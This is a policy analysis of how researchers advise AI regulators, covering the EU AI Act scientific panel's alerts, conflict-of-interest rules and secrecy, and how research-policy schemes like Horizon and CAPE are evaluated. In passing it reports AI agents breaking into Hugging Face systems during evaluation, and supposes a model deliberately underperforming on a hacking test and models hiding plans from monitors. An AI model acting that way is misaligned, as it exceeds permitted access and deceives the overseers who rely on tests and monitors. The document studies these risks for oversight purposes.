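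The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members receive no fee for an alert they start themselves. The Commission also covers travel to meetings. A careful alert could take weeks of work, so the members most likely to write one are those whose employers already pay them to study dangerous models. Many of these employers are AI safety organisations.

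### Requested advice and help for national authorities

Most of the panel's work will probably be advising the Office on request, such as on how to evaluate a model's hacking ability or whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must then check whether the evaluation would compromise the member's other work for the panel, and reassign that work if so.

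National *market surveillance authorities*, which check that AI systems on sale follow the law, can also ask for help. Their requests go through the AI Office, which weighs them against the experts' available time and the needs of other countries.

| | Qualified alert | Requested advice | Help for a national authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Panel members | The AI Office | The national authority, with the AI Office's approval |
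| Who does the work | Members who take it up, perhaps with an appointed rapporteur | Usually a rapporteur and two contributors | A rapporteur and two contributors |
| Vote of the whole panel | A majority of members | Left to the panel's rules of procedure | Left to the panel's rules of procedure |
| AI Office's deadline | Two weeks to act or close the alert | None | Two weeks to accept or refuse the request |
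| Publication | No explicit duty | Required, except for secrets | Required, except for secrets |

When officials request advice, they already know what they want to ask. The panel can also use alerts, which the Commission has least control over, to warn them about problems they hadn't thought to ask about, much as a researcher on secondment may notice a problem that her colleagues would have missed. Alerts may be the panel's most valuable function because AI is changing quickly.

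### Independence from developers

Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, a member can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call for applications is stricter and rules out any contract with a provider from the day of application to the end of the term. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission changed the conflict-of-interest rules significantly between the draft regulation and the final one.

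Members must also publish a declaration of interests. It covers jobs, consultancies, advisory posts, research support and expert testimony from the past five years, and current shareholdings above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field. It must also include relevant interests of their partners, children and parents. Members must keep what they learn on the panel confidential, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't.

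Neither the regulation nor the call settles whether someone can sit on the panel if her organisation tests models for a developer. Suppose she runs a nonprofit, and a developer pays it €300,000 to test a model before release. Read literally, the rules let her sit on the panel, because the developer's contract is with the nonprofit and not with her. But the nonprofit pays her salary, and she may depend on the contract as much as if she had signed it in her own name. The call clearly excludes a freelance tester who has her own contract with a developer, even if it is worth only €3,000.

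The nonprofit's director would still have to declare her connection. Applicants must list support that their research organisation has received, including non-monetary support, so free access to a model would probably count. A fee for testing may not be "research support", but a final question covers anything else that could appear to undermine independence. The form has spaces for the company's name, the dates and a description, but not for the sum, so a reader might not be able to tell whether the developer had paid her organisation €3,000 or €300,000.

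European Commission staff decide case by case whether a declared interest is a conflict. They can reject an applicant, appoint her without limits, or appoint her but exclude her from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations and biographies, so anyone can check whether Hobbhahn, Wijk or Gleave named a developer, but the regulation does not require it to publish the restrictions it imposes. An outsider could therefore know that a member's organisation had worked for a developer but not whether she could vote on an alert about that developer's model.

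Abstentions also make an alert harder to pass. The regulation requires a majority of the panel's members, apparently not just of those who vote. If ten members had to abstain because of ties to a large developer, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. Alerts would therefore be hardest to pass when they concern the developers with the most ties to researchers. The panel can't lower the required majority, but it could reduce the problem through its rules of procedure, for example by asking members to resolve foreseeable conflicts before an alert comes up.

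### Two views of industry ties

Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues that the best AI researchers often have some industry ties, such as research grants or red-teaming contracts, and that the panel can include them if enough other members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. It also calls for members in their twenties and thirties who are working on the newest models, rather than a panel of retirees.

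*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission cannot manage all the resulting conflicts of interest. It adds that developers will win court challenges to the Commission's decisions if the panel isn't objectively impartial, citing a recent pharmaceuticals case.

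The argument for group impartiality works fairly well for a vote of 60 people, where a few conflicted members can rarely change the result. It is much weaker for the panel's written work, which just three people may do. The Commission already has to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks. It could reasonably accept members with ties to companies but refuse to make them rapporteurs or contributors on files about those companies. This would keep most of the expertise and remove the easiest grounds for a legal challenge.

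The contract rule doesn't cover campaigning. In September 2026, Moës's think tank, The Future Society, and two other organisations issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement urged governments to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors with less and less human involvement. The panel discussed the same subject two weeks later. The Future Society was also behind the open letter to EU leaders, which according to Uuk called for every available measure against developers, up to fines and removal from the market.

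Members have to declare positions in which they defended an opinion in the field, but they can keep those positions. That seems right, because barring everyone with a public view on loss of control would exclude much of the relevant expertise. But a developer facing an alert would bring up members' public statements, so the panel would be wise to have the alert drafted by members less committed to a public view.

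The panel's independence from the Commission gets less attention. Members may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission appoints them, assigns and pays for most of their tasks, and helps run their secretariat. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist listed as a panel member, has also become Lead Scientific Adviser, apparently to the AI Office. Such close ties make officials more likely to listen to members, but they could also make members slower to send an alert about a model that the Office has chosen to leave alone.

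### What the panel has done so far

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It discussed incidents in which developers lost control of their models, recursive self-improvement, and *monitorability*, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the requests about safety incidents that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a documented case of use, the third step in the results chain, within about six months of the members' appointment, but a modest one because the Commission has not published which questions came from the panel. The panel may well have suggested the technical question about models becoming harder to monitor, since it matches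 an item on the agenda of 9 October. But the Commission may have put monitorability on the agenda because it already planned to ask about it.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. AI Office staff described their first enforcement actions and asked members to propose topics. The members then discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Earlier that month, the chair and vice-chair had met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes industry and campaign groups.

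No qualified alert has been made public. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert, formal opinion or rules of procedure. This is only weak evidence that the panel has sent no alert, because the Commission has no clear duty to announce one.

### What outsiders can see

The Commission must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations, the panel's rules of procedure, and the participants and conclusions of its hearings. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain trade secrets or confidential business information, or concern the EU's strategic interests. The public should therefore be able to read an opinion on how to test monitors in general, but perhaps not one on a named company's monitor.

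The regulation does not require publication of votes, drafts, requests for company documents or the AI Office's replies to those requests. National governments see more through the AI Board. The Office must report regularly to the Board on the panel's document requests and inform it before acting on an alert, but the Board may not hear of an alert that the Office closes without acting.

This secrecy prevents outsiders from reading and disputing the EU panel's reasoning, whereas anyone can do so with a public brief from a United Nations panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on one of that summer's incidents, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 40 experts found that basic security practices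 had been overlooked, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

The EU panel met about loss-of-control incidents 18 days later, and the Commission published only the meeting's topics. Yoshua Bengio sits on both panels and co-chairs the UN one. The EU panel has good reason to be more secretive, because it may have to discuss confidential files and investigations that a developer doesn't know about. In return, it can help put questions to OpenAI that the company is legally required to answer.

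The Commission could lift some of the secrecy without harming anyone by publishing each year how many alerts the panel sent, how many the Office closed without acting, and how many requests for documents it refused. With only a few alerts a year, it might have to delay the figures so that nobody could guess which company was involved.

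## What schemes measure

The EU panel has to keep much of its work secret, which limits what it can publish about its results. Most schemes don't have this restriction but still publish little. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) listed 1,923 activities that promote contact between researchers and policymakers, and found public evaluations of only about 6%.

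### Few schemes have a public evaluation

The team included the two researchers who wrote the interview study of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC). From December 2019 they searched websites, strategy documents and published evaluations. They tried to list every relevant organisation in the UK, including research funders, universities, learned societies and think tanks, but looked only at a selection of prominent ones abroad. The final list covers 513 organisations in over 40 countries.

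*Are research-policy engagement activities informed by policy theory and evidence?* (Hopkins, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier stage of the work, when the team had listed 346 organisations. The team interviewed eight experts, held a workshop with more than 35 people and surveyed a sample of the organisations. The survey led them to add another 162, nearly a third of the final total, so the desk search had missed many organisations and the list is probably still incomplete.

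The team sorted the activities into nine practices:

| Practice | Example | Activities | Evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disseminating research | Policy briefs | 503 | 26 (5%) |
| Formal requests for evidence | Scientific advisory committees | 174 | 2 (1%) |
| Facilitating access to research | Rapid reviews on request | 293 | 23 (8%) |
| Building decision-makers' skills | Courses on using evidence | 252 | 28 (11%) |
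| Building researchers' skills | Secondments and internships | 253 | 9 (4%) |
| Building partnerships | Joint research projects, networks | 286 | 28 (10%) |
| Strategic leadership | Advocacy for using evidence | 257 | 4 (2%) |
| Rewarding impact | Prizes | 58 | 0 |
| Creating infrastructure and posts | Policy engagement staff at universities | 245 | 21 (9%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts, so two differ slightly from the published figures. Many activities fall under more than one practice, so the rows add up to 2,321, more than the total of 1,923 activities. The 6% is 141 evaluated entries out of 2,321. The team found 57 separate evaluations, fewer than 141 because one evaluation can cover several activities, and 57 is 3% of 1,923.

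The standard for an evaluation was also low. A few were independent and robust, but most were annual or end-of-project summaries, often written by people who had worked on the project. Oliver and colleagues found no robust evaluation that convincingly showed an effect on officials' use of evidence or on society. They could not see evaluations that organisations kept private, and their search ended two months before the RPC's congressional trial was published in February 2021.

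Two of the least evaluated practices matter a great deal for AI. One is formal requests for evidence, the category the EU's Scientific Panel falls under, where 2 of 174 activities had been evaluated. The other is building researchers' skills, which includes secondments and had 9 evaluations for 253 activities. Those nine evaluations mostly found that the researcher benefited and the host temporarily gained some capacity, but that the home employer gained little.

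Oliver and colleagues attribute much of the problem to vague aims. Few schemes defined success in advance, and many aimed at something as broad as "policy change". A scheme needs a measure that suits the step it can plausibly affect. A newsletter is unlikely to change policy, but its publisher could check whether officials read it and whether any of them replied.

### What schemes measure at each step

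The results chain is a convenient way to sort the measures in use:

| Step | What schemes measure | How they collect it | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Applications, placements, meetings, requests for evidence | Forms, calendars and email logs | The scheme's staff |
| Understanding | Knowledge of a subject, attitudes to research | Surveys, ideally before and after | The officials and researchers who took part |
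| Use | How often officials say they used research | Surveys and interviews | Officials |
| Use | Citations, research language in bills or posts | Searching and reading public documents | Coders, often from the scheme's own team |
| Changed decision | Laws, programmes or projects credited to the scheme | Interviews and testimonials | Participants, usually ones the scheme has picked |

Contact figures, such as the RPC's count of 79 requests from ten offices, take almost no effort to collect because a scheme has to keep these records anyway. A fellow's next job also measures contact, since it shows where she works but not what anyone learned from her.

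Surveys of understanding mix factual questions, such as the one the RPC asked its researchers about lobbying rules, with questions about attitudes, such as how much an official values research. Attitude questions have no right answer, so the scheme depends on the official answering frankly.

A scheme can measure whether officials use research by asking them or by reading what they write. British funders have mostly relied on written records, according to Hopkins and colleagues, who mention citations and the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research. Universities describe the effects of their research in their submissions to that assessment, so the researchers themselves report on its use.

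This field has no standard measure of better outcomes, and to measure them, a scheme for AI safety would have to count disasters that did not happen.

### Horizon's success rates

The success rates quoted for the Horizon fellowship are all close to 100%, but they measure different things. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending Horizon by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives a placement rate of 100% for more than 50 fellows. It also says everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. The page calls Antony Blinken Secretary of State, so it probably dates from before 2025.

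In 2025 Horizon advertised that all its alumni had gone on to policy, public service or graduate study. At least one had presumably gone to graduate school by then, and the longer list of outcomes kept the rate at 100%. The more recent figure of over 90% counts only full-time roles in policy and government, so the lower figure doesn't show that fellows have become more likely to leave.

A hypothetical fellowship shows how much such a rate can depend on definitions. Suppose 60 people accept a place. Four give up before finding a host, and six more leave their host early to join companies. Of the 50 who finish, 30 take full-time government jobs, three of them at an AI regulator. Another 16 go to think tanks and similar bodies, and four go to graduate school.

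| Definition of success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placed, out of those who completed the search for a host | 56 of 56 | 100% |
| Placed, out of those who accepted a place | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Finished, then went into policy, government or graduate study | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Finished, then took a full-time job in policy or government | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Finished, then took a full-time job in government | 30 of 50 | 60% |
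| Accepted a place, and later took a full-time job in government | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Finished, then took a job at a regulator of AI | 3 of 50 | 6% |

All these rates are accurate. A funder who wants more experts in American policy work in general can reasonably use the 92%, while one who wants regulators to have better technical advice should ask for the 6%. Horizon could resolve most of the doubt by publishing how many people accepted a place, how many left at each stage, and where each cohort worked a year later.

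The placement rate is some evidence of demand, but an offer from a host that gets the fellow for free is weaker evidence of her value than an offer from an office that has to pay her. The 100% figure also combines think tanks with government offices, since Founders Pledge lists Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment alongside the Senate and the Department of Commerce.

Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows and other people who work in American policy. Everyone it asked outside Horizon praised Horizon's ability to win good placements. Every fellow it interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. The fellows' answers are more useful than the placement rate because they concern the difference the scheme made. However, they come from a handful of people whom Horizon had selected and had paid or was still paying,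 and Founders Pledge says it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

Founders Pledge's assessment makes more sense as a basis for deciding whether to fund Horizon. A donor wants to know whether Horizon can turn extra money into extra fellows, and a record of filling every place is good evidence that it can. Founders Pledge then assumes that more experts in government will lead to better policy. This is plausible, but none of its figures measure the effect on policy.

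### The Royal Academy of Engineering's report

The Royal Academy of Engineering, a British learned society, runs a scheme that is also called a fellowship but works more like matching. Its fellows, mostly officials, each bring a policy question to the Academy, which introduces them to engineers who can help and teaches them *systems thinking*, a way of analysing problems with many interacting parts.

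The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Policy Fellowships Programme Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives two main figures, both about contact. Twenty fellows met 181 engineers in 2025, or about nine each if no engineer met two fellows. The programme has had 105 fellows since 2019, and the Academy counts 35 of them under government departments and 28 under public bodies and regulators.

This breakdown depends on which of a person's jobs is counted, and the Academy seems to have used the current job for at least some people. It lists Apple under industry, though the only Apple employee in the report, Alex Meek-Holmes, was a senior civil servant when he did the fellowship.

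The Academy relies on stories from fellows for the later steps of the chain. Elena Gillies, who is responsible for implementing Britain's self-driving vehicle law, had 13 long discussions with experts in fields such as AI, ethics and regulation. In a clear case of conceptual use, she started by asking what the authorisation rules should be and ended up asking how the whole regulatory framework should fit together.

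Frank Hemmes's experience is probably the closest to what an AI regulator could expect, because he is head of enforcement at Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. He wanted Ofgem's separate compliance teams to work together, but the project stalled because of budget problems, the regulator's structure and his lack of a mandate. He later designed a way of working for another team, and he doubts he would have volunteered to do so without the fellowship. A count of completed projects would have missed this benefit.

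The Academy deserves credit for publishing setbacks like this one. Another fellow, Frances Downey, had planned to develop her work on innovation culture with a team at a public research funder, but the team changed its priorities after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The largest claim in the Academy's report is that Meek-Holmes's work on making internet-connected devices secure from the start contributed to an Act of Parliament. He ran that work as part of his job. The question he took to the fellowship was about industrial machinery, and he found no neat solution to it. The report doesn't show what the fellowship added to the Act.

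The Academy followed up nine of its 105 fellows in detail and does not say how it chose them. Their stories can't show how often a fellowship changes a decision. If the Academy asked all 105 the same few questions, including whether anything they did turned out differently because of the fellowship, it could publish the share who said yes. The answers would still be the fellows' own opinions, but they would include those of disappointed fellows.

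Comparing Horizon's figures with the Academy's cannot show which scheme is better, because a Horizon fellow spends a year in an office, while an Academy fellow keeps her job and has a series of meetings.

### Surveying congressional staff

The RPC's team built a more careful instrument, the Legislative Use of Research Survey. Long, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *A new measure to understand the role of science in US Congress*, gave 68 questions to 80 congressional staffers. The questions formed five scales:

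1. how often staff used research at different stages of policymaking
2. how valuable they thought research was for their work
3. how often they dealt with researchers
4. how often they got information from general sources such as the internet
5. how often they got it from research sources such as university experts

The team then used *factor analysis*, a statistical check on whether answers to related questions rise and fall together. If staffers who say they value research for drafting bills also say they value it for hearings, the two questions probably measure the same attitude. The team dropped questions that did not fit their scale and kept 35. The shorter version fitted the data much better, but some of that improvement is automatic when a team removes the worst-fitting questions and tests the rest on the same 80 people.

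Hoelscher and colleagues used a version of the survey in Texas. Staff answered each question from 1 to 5, and the team added up the answers. The scale for the value of research had six questions, so scores could run from 6 to 30. A staffer who answers 4 every time scores 24. If she later answers 5 on two questions, her score rises to 26, an increase of 8%.

Getting answers from busy staff is the hard part. In *Pulling back the curtain* (2021), Long, Smith and colleagues report that 50.8% of the staff they emailed replied, and 64% of those agreed to take part. So about a third of everyone they emailed agreed, compared with 9% to 15% in earlier studies. They warn others to expect laborious follow-up by email.

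A survey for a regulator could borrow more from *SEER*, a questionnaire for the staff of policy agencies. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* used it to ask staff what they had done in the past six months, such as looking for studies, judging their quality or talking to researchers. Staff also said whether they had used research in each of four ways: the familiar conceptual, instrumental and tactical uses, and *imposed* use, in which staff turn to research because their organisation requires it.

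Imposed use could be common at the AI Office, since the AI Act requires certain developers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods. An official might cite a paper on testing only because she has to reference the state of the art in her file. A survey without a category for imposed use would probably record that she used research to make a decision.

### Coding bills and other documents

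Coding starts from what officials have written, and in its simplest version a computer searches for keywords. *Bills with research language more likely to advance through legislative process* (2022) describes a Penn State study that did this. Bills with words for a type of study, such as "clinical trial", were 65% more likely to get out of committee than bills without research language. Bills with words for methods, such as "collect data", were 32% more likely to become law. As with the similar finding for behavioural health bills, the reason may simply be that better-prepared bills contain more of these words.

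Human coders can also record what the research is for. Penn State's *Exploring legislative frameworks for leveraging and measuring research use* describes four purposes, which invented clauses from an AI bill can illustrate:

- Defining a problem. "Tests have found that AI agents can hide their plans from monitors."
- Reinforcing effective practice. "Developers shall use a monitoring method that has passed an independent test."
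- Generating knowledge. "The agency shall study how often monitors fail."
- Disseminating findings. "The agency shall publish the results of that study."

A keyword search might count all four clauses as research language, but only the first two draw on existing research. Sorting clauses by purpose therefore recovers some of the detail the congressional trial lost by recording only whether a bill contained such language. Coding bills this way is slow, and by the time of the *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2021), the RPC's team had coded 127 bills on children and families.

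Unlike surveys, documents take none of officials' time, and researchers can use them to study the years before a scheme began. But coders see only what was written down. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Evidence & Policy, 2024) reports that communication, including speeches, hearings, media releases and conversation, is one of the most frequent uses of science in Congress. Coders could add transcripts and press releases to the bills, but not private conversations.

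At an AI regulator, the equivalent documents would be information requests, internal assessments and orders to developers. Coders could check whether the regulator asked for a monitor's catch rate under specific conditions or only for "details of monitoring". Most of these files are confidential, so the regulator would have to code them itself or give someone else clearance to do it. The coders would also need new keywords, because "evaluation" and "red teaming" appear in almost any document about a frontier model, whether or not its author has read any research.

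### The case for simple counts

Counts are the simplest of these measures, but every scheme should start with them. A scheme that fails to bring people together can't improve anything further along the chain, and a count shows this within weeks. Suppose a matching service for the AI Office costs €300,000 a year and receives six requests in that time. At €50,000 per request, its funder can see that something is wrong without a survey of attitudes. The funder could have asked officials why they weren't using the service after three months, when there had been only one or two requests.

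Counts also help explain other results. The Canadian trial of knowledge brokers recorded contacts with departments, so readers could tell whether a broker's advice was unhelpful or many departments had hardly met the broker.

Schemes can be compared if they are of the same kind and count the same things. Horizon and TechCongress could both report how many people applied, accepted a place, started, finished and still worked in government a year later. Two matching services could report how many requests they received, the share they answered before the official's deadline, and how many officials asked a second question. Repeat requests are especially informative because a busy official is unlikely to return to a service that wasted her time.

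Secrecy also hinders counts less than it hinders the other measures. A regulator could not publish a researcher's advice on an open investigation, or even let an outside coder read it, but it could still report, for example, that its staff put 14 questions to outside experts last year and received 11 answers in time.

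## What the measures miss

A scheme can run many activities and have grateful participants without changing any of a regulator's decisions. A clear example is the evaluation of Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE), an English programme that linked academics with national and local government.

### The evaluation of CAPE

Five universities ran CAPE with the Government Office for Science, Parliament's science office and the innovation agency Nesta. CAPE's *The Art of the Possible* (2025) puts its funding at £3.9 million. CAPE offered fellowships that sent academics into policy bodies and brought officials into universities, seed funding for joint projects, training, and events where the two groups could meet.

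Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025), in *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, evaluated the programme between 2021 and 2024. They interviewed 129 people, observed 32 activities and received 42 survey responses, a response rate of 27%. The survey asked what kinds of change people had experienced:

| Change | Respondents reporting it (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Skills and capabilities | 29 |
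| Relationships or trust | 27 |
| Understanding of an issue | 26 |
| Persuading others of a view or course of action | 23 |
| Attitudes to engagement | 19 |
| Content or direction of a decision or policy | 17 |
| Meeting an employer's requirement | 6 |

The figure of 17 out of 42 is less encouraging than it looks, because in interviews participants mostly described effects they hoped for rather than giving examples. One official "would like to have brought in new evidence to the department" after a fellowship. The evaluators found no evidence that CAPE had affected policy processes or outcomes.

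The survey figure is likely to be too high, because people who gained something are more likely to reply. The response rate implies that about 156 people were eligible, so if none of those who didn't reply had seen any influence on a decision, the true share would be 11%. Just over half of the respondents worked for universities, and some of them may not have known what officials did with their advice.

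CAPE may have had effects that the evaluators did not find. They interviewed most participants only once, often before a decision could have changed, and the programme's design did not let them compare types of intervention. But CAPE's award paid for the evaluation and many interviewees were receiving CAPE money, so the evaluators and those interviewees had some reason to mention any success they knew of.

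CAPE also mostly helped people who needed it least. In its survey, 86% of respondents already had experience working across research and policy, and panels tended to favour seed fund proposals that involved an existing CAPE partner or fellow. Coordinators spent a lot of time arranging contracts and meetings for the fellowships, but one visiting official still compared the result to "speed-dating academics."

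In its closing summary, CAPE (2025) counts over 60 partners and over 100 events. These figures are compatible with everything the evaluators found.

### From activity to benefit

A funder who treats 100 events as a sign of better policy is relying on an argument with several premises. For an AI regulator, they are:

1. The regulator lacked some piece of knowledge.
2. The scheme supplied it.
3. The regulator would not have got it otherwise.
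4. It reached the people making a decision, in time.
5. The decision was better as a result.
6. The improvement was worth more than the research the expert would otherwise have done.

Schemes usually assume that the regulator lacks knowledge. CAPE (2024) traces the programme to the Brexit referendum, after which its founders thought the government would need far more expertise to handle hundreds of policy responsibilities returning from the EU. A whole government could plausibly lack expertise, but a particular office may instead lack time, legal powers or a company's data. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in 2026, its own testing institute already had technical staff and test results. One member of CAPE's delivery team wondered whether officials might sometimes do better with a little more expertise of their own than with more academics.

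The scheme may also fail to supply the missing knowledge. CAPE's *Research to Policy Fellowships* (2024) lists reports, evidence syntheses, training programmes and toolkits among the outputs of its fellowships. But a fellow can finish a report from which officials learn nothing new, and a log of meetings would not show whether the expert had a useful answer.

### What would have happened anyway

A scheme's apparent cost depends most on the assumption that the regulator would not have got the knowledge without it. Suppose a fellowship places 60 people at $128,000 each, or $7.68 million in total, and 54 of them (90%) stay in policy work afterwards. The cost per person who stays is about $142,000. If 42 of the 54 would have entered policy work without the fellowship, it added only 12 people, at a cost of $640,000 each.

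| What the funder counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows placed | 60 | $128,000 |
| Fellows who stayed in policy | 54 | about $142,000 |
| Fellows who stayed and would not have entered policy otherwise | 12 | $640,000 |

The fellowship could truthfully advertise the 54. But a funder who wants more experts in policy has gained only 12, so each one cost four and a half times as much as the advertised number suggests.

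The cost of each additional person in policy depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered policy anyway, which schemes rarely try to measure. If only 30 would have, each additional one costs $320,000. If 50 would have, each costs $1.92 million. The retention rate is 90% in every case. Careful selection can raise the cost, because a panel that picks the applicants most committed to policy will pick many who would have entered it anyway.

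The $640,000 is only a rough guide to value for money. It is based on the whole cost of the fellowship, although the fellows also did a year's work for their hosts. Some of the 42 may have started sooner or reached a more useful office because of the fellowship. But some of the 12 may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would have filled. If that happened in six cases, the fellowship added six experts at $1.28 million each.

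Fellows can truthfully say that a scheme influenced their choice of career, as Horizon's did, and still be among the 42, because the influence may not have changed their decision. Comparing fellows with similar people who did not get a place would give a better estimate.

The same reasoning applies to a single piece of advice. Without a matching service, an official might have phoned a former colleague and got the same answer two days later. The service would then have saved two days, which matters a great deal only if the decision is due soon.

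### From advice to a better decision

An official can learn something useful without passing it on to colleagues. Evidence & Policy Blog's *Building bridges between research and policy* (2025), on the British fellowships funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, concludes that trusting relationships are often the key to getting research used, but that high staff turnover makes them hard to maintain. If an official working on a case learns how to test a monitor in March and changes jobs in April, her successor may decide the case in June without knowing that anyone had asked how to test the monitor.

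Schemes also have a reason to target people who have less say over policy. Hopkins and colleagues point out that British researchers can most easily show influence on Parliament, where the record is public, although influencing a House of Commons committee is not the same as influencing policy. Ministers and civil servants matter more, but researchers find them harder to reach, and influence on them is harder to prove.

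Advice can change a decision for the worse. Suppose a researcher assures the AI Office that a model's low score on a hacking test is reliable, and the Office drops its plan to demand stronger safeguards. In fact, the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The scheme would accurately record a meeting, a satisfied official, instrumental use and a changed decision, even though the public would be less safe.

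None of the main studies of these schemes would have caught such a mistake. CAPE's survey asked whether engagement had informed a decision, but not whether the decision was good. The trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC) checked bills for research language, but a bill can cite a study that its drafters misread.

This danger is greater in AI because the research is new. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities and others sent to American agencies. Of the comments' citations to research articles, 42% were to preprints, which had not yet been through peer review. Preprints leave an official with no technical training one fewer way to tell good research from bad, though many are sound and peer review misses plenty of errors.

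The last premise concerns the expert's time. *The dark side of coproduction* (Oliver, Kothari and Mays, 2019) describes what health researchers give up when they do research jointly with officials, patients or other users. They lose time for publications, grant applications and teaching, and may end up answering dull local questions. Oliver, Kothari and Mays write that, in their experience, these costs often fall on junior and temporary staff, women and people of colour.

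Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020) replied in *Lost in the shadows* that this critique defined co-production too broadly and neglected democratic reasons for involving the public in research. The reply is less relevant to links with AI regulators. A safety researcher who spends a year in government loses a year of research however co-production is defined, and she is there as an expert, not to represent the public.

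Government postings take researchers away from their research, and the loss could be large because the field is small. If forty people can judge a particular kind of monitor and four of them take year-long posts, the field loses a tenth of its capacity to improve tests of that monitor during that year. A better test would help every regulator, while a posting mainly helps one. A researcher may return with a better idea of what regulators need, which offsets some of the loss, but an evaluation of the scheme that ignores her lost research time will overstate its benefit.

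If a funder thinks each of the six premises is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of being true for a typical fellow. That is a much weaker case than a 90% retention rate suggests, but it can still justify the funding, since one good decision about a dangerous model could be worth more than many fellowships cost.

### Benefits that leave no record

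So far the errors have mostly flattered the schemes. Counts also leave out some of their best work.

A researcher may prevent a bad rule. Suppose the AI Office drafts guidance that developers should train their models until a monitor no longer flags the models' written reasoning. A researcher warns that this could teach a model to hide its plans from the monitor, and the Office deletes the sentence before anyone outside sees it. In the RPC's trial, a congressional office that dropped a bad bill for similar reasons would have introduced one fewer bill, and its score for research language would have stayed the same or fallen.

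Changes in how officials think are also hard to count. A visiting official told CAPE's evaluators that conversations with academics had been "very mind-expanding." By the time such a change affects a decision, the official may have forgotten where the idea came from.

Governments deliberately keep other advice private. One academic in a CAPE project said a government partner responded to finished research with "Thank you very much, but we are never publishing that." An official explained that findings can make life difficult for people balancing political, economic and social demands. Both thought this kind of work depended on trust. A scheme evaluated only by public citations would have to break that trust or leave its most sensitive work out of its results. The AI Office's investigations would pose the same problem.

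These omissions matter more because people change their behaviour to suit the measure. Hopkins and colleagues describe a trade-off between the substance of influence and its visibility. For example, a researcher's afternoon testifying at a televised hearing will look better in an annual report than a month spent helping officials fix one definition in their guidance.

Martin (2025), in *Leading research–policy engagement*, found similar pressure when he interviewed the leaders of 12 British organisations that bring evidence to officials. Most saw building relationships with officials as their most important activity, but it was hard to quantify. One leader complained that "everyone likes the idea of brokerage, but no one wants to pay for it." Several organisations began by working on many subjects, which helped them show activity, but later concentrated on fewer because real influence took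 so many resources. A funder who rewards the number of activities in the first year therefore encourages a strategy that experienced leaders gave up. These leaders were judging their own work, and Martin has run such initiatives himself, but their account fits that of CAPE's evaluators, who saw a lot of activity in response to whatever opportunities came up.

### Harms that look like success

Officials sometimes consult researchers only so that they can say they did. A host of one CAPE event found it useful "to say that we have spoken to a range of experts." Counting events gives that one the same weight as an event that changed an official's mind.

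How American agencies handle public comments gives some idea of how often officials acknowledge outside advice without following it. Submitting a written comment is different from being linked with a regulator, but agencies leave a record of what they did with comments. Tran and colleagues report that Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court.

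*When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and less often when commenters wanted a different policy. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, found that mass comment campaigns affected how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled comments but not the substance of its rules.

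These figures show that a citation is poor evidence of influence. A scheme for AI researchers would have the same problem if it counted how often a regulator mentioned its experts. The figures don't mean that two-thirds of consultation is for show, because an agency that rejects a comment may have considered it carefully and had good reasons.

Totals can also hide dependence on a few people. Two matching services might each answer 60 questions a year, one using 40 researchers and the other sending 45 of its questions to the same three. The second service may give better answers if those three are the best in the field. But if they share a mistaken belief about how models behave under testing, the mistake could affect all 45 answers, and the officials who receive them may not hear from anyone who disagrees.

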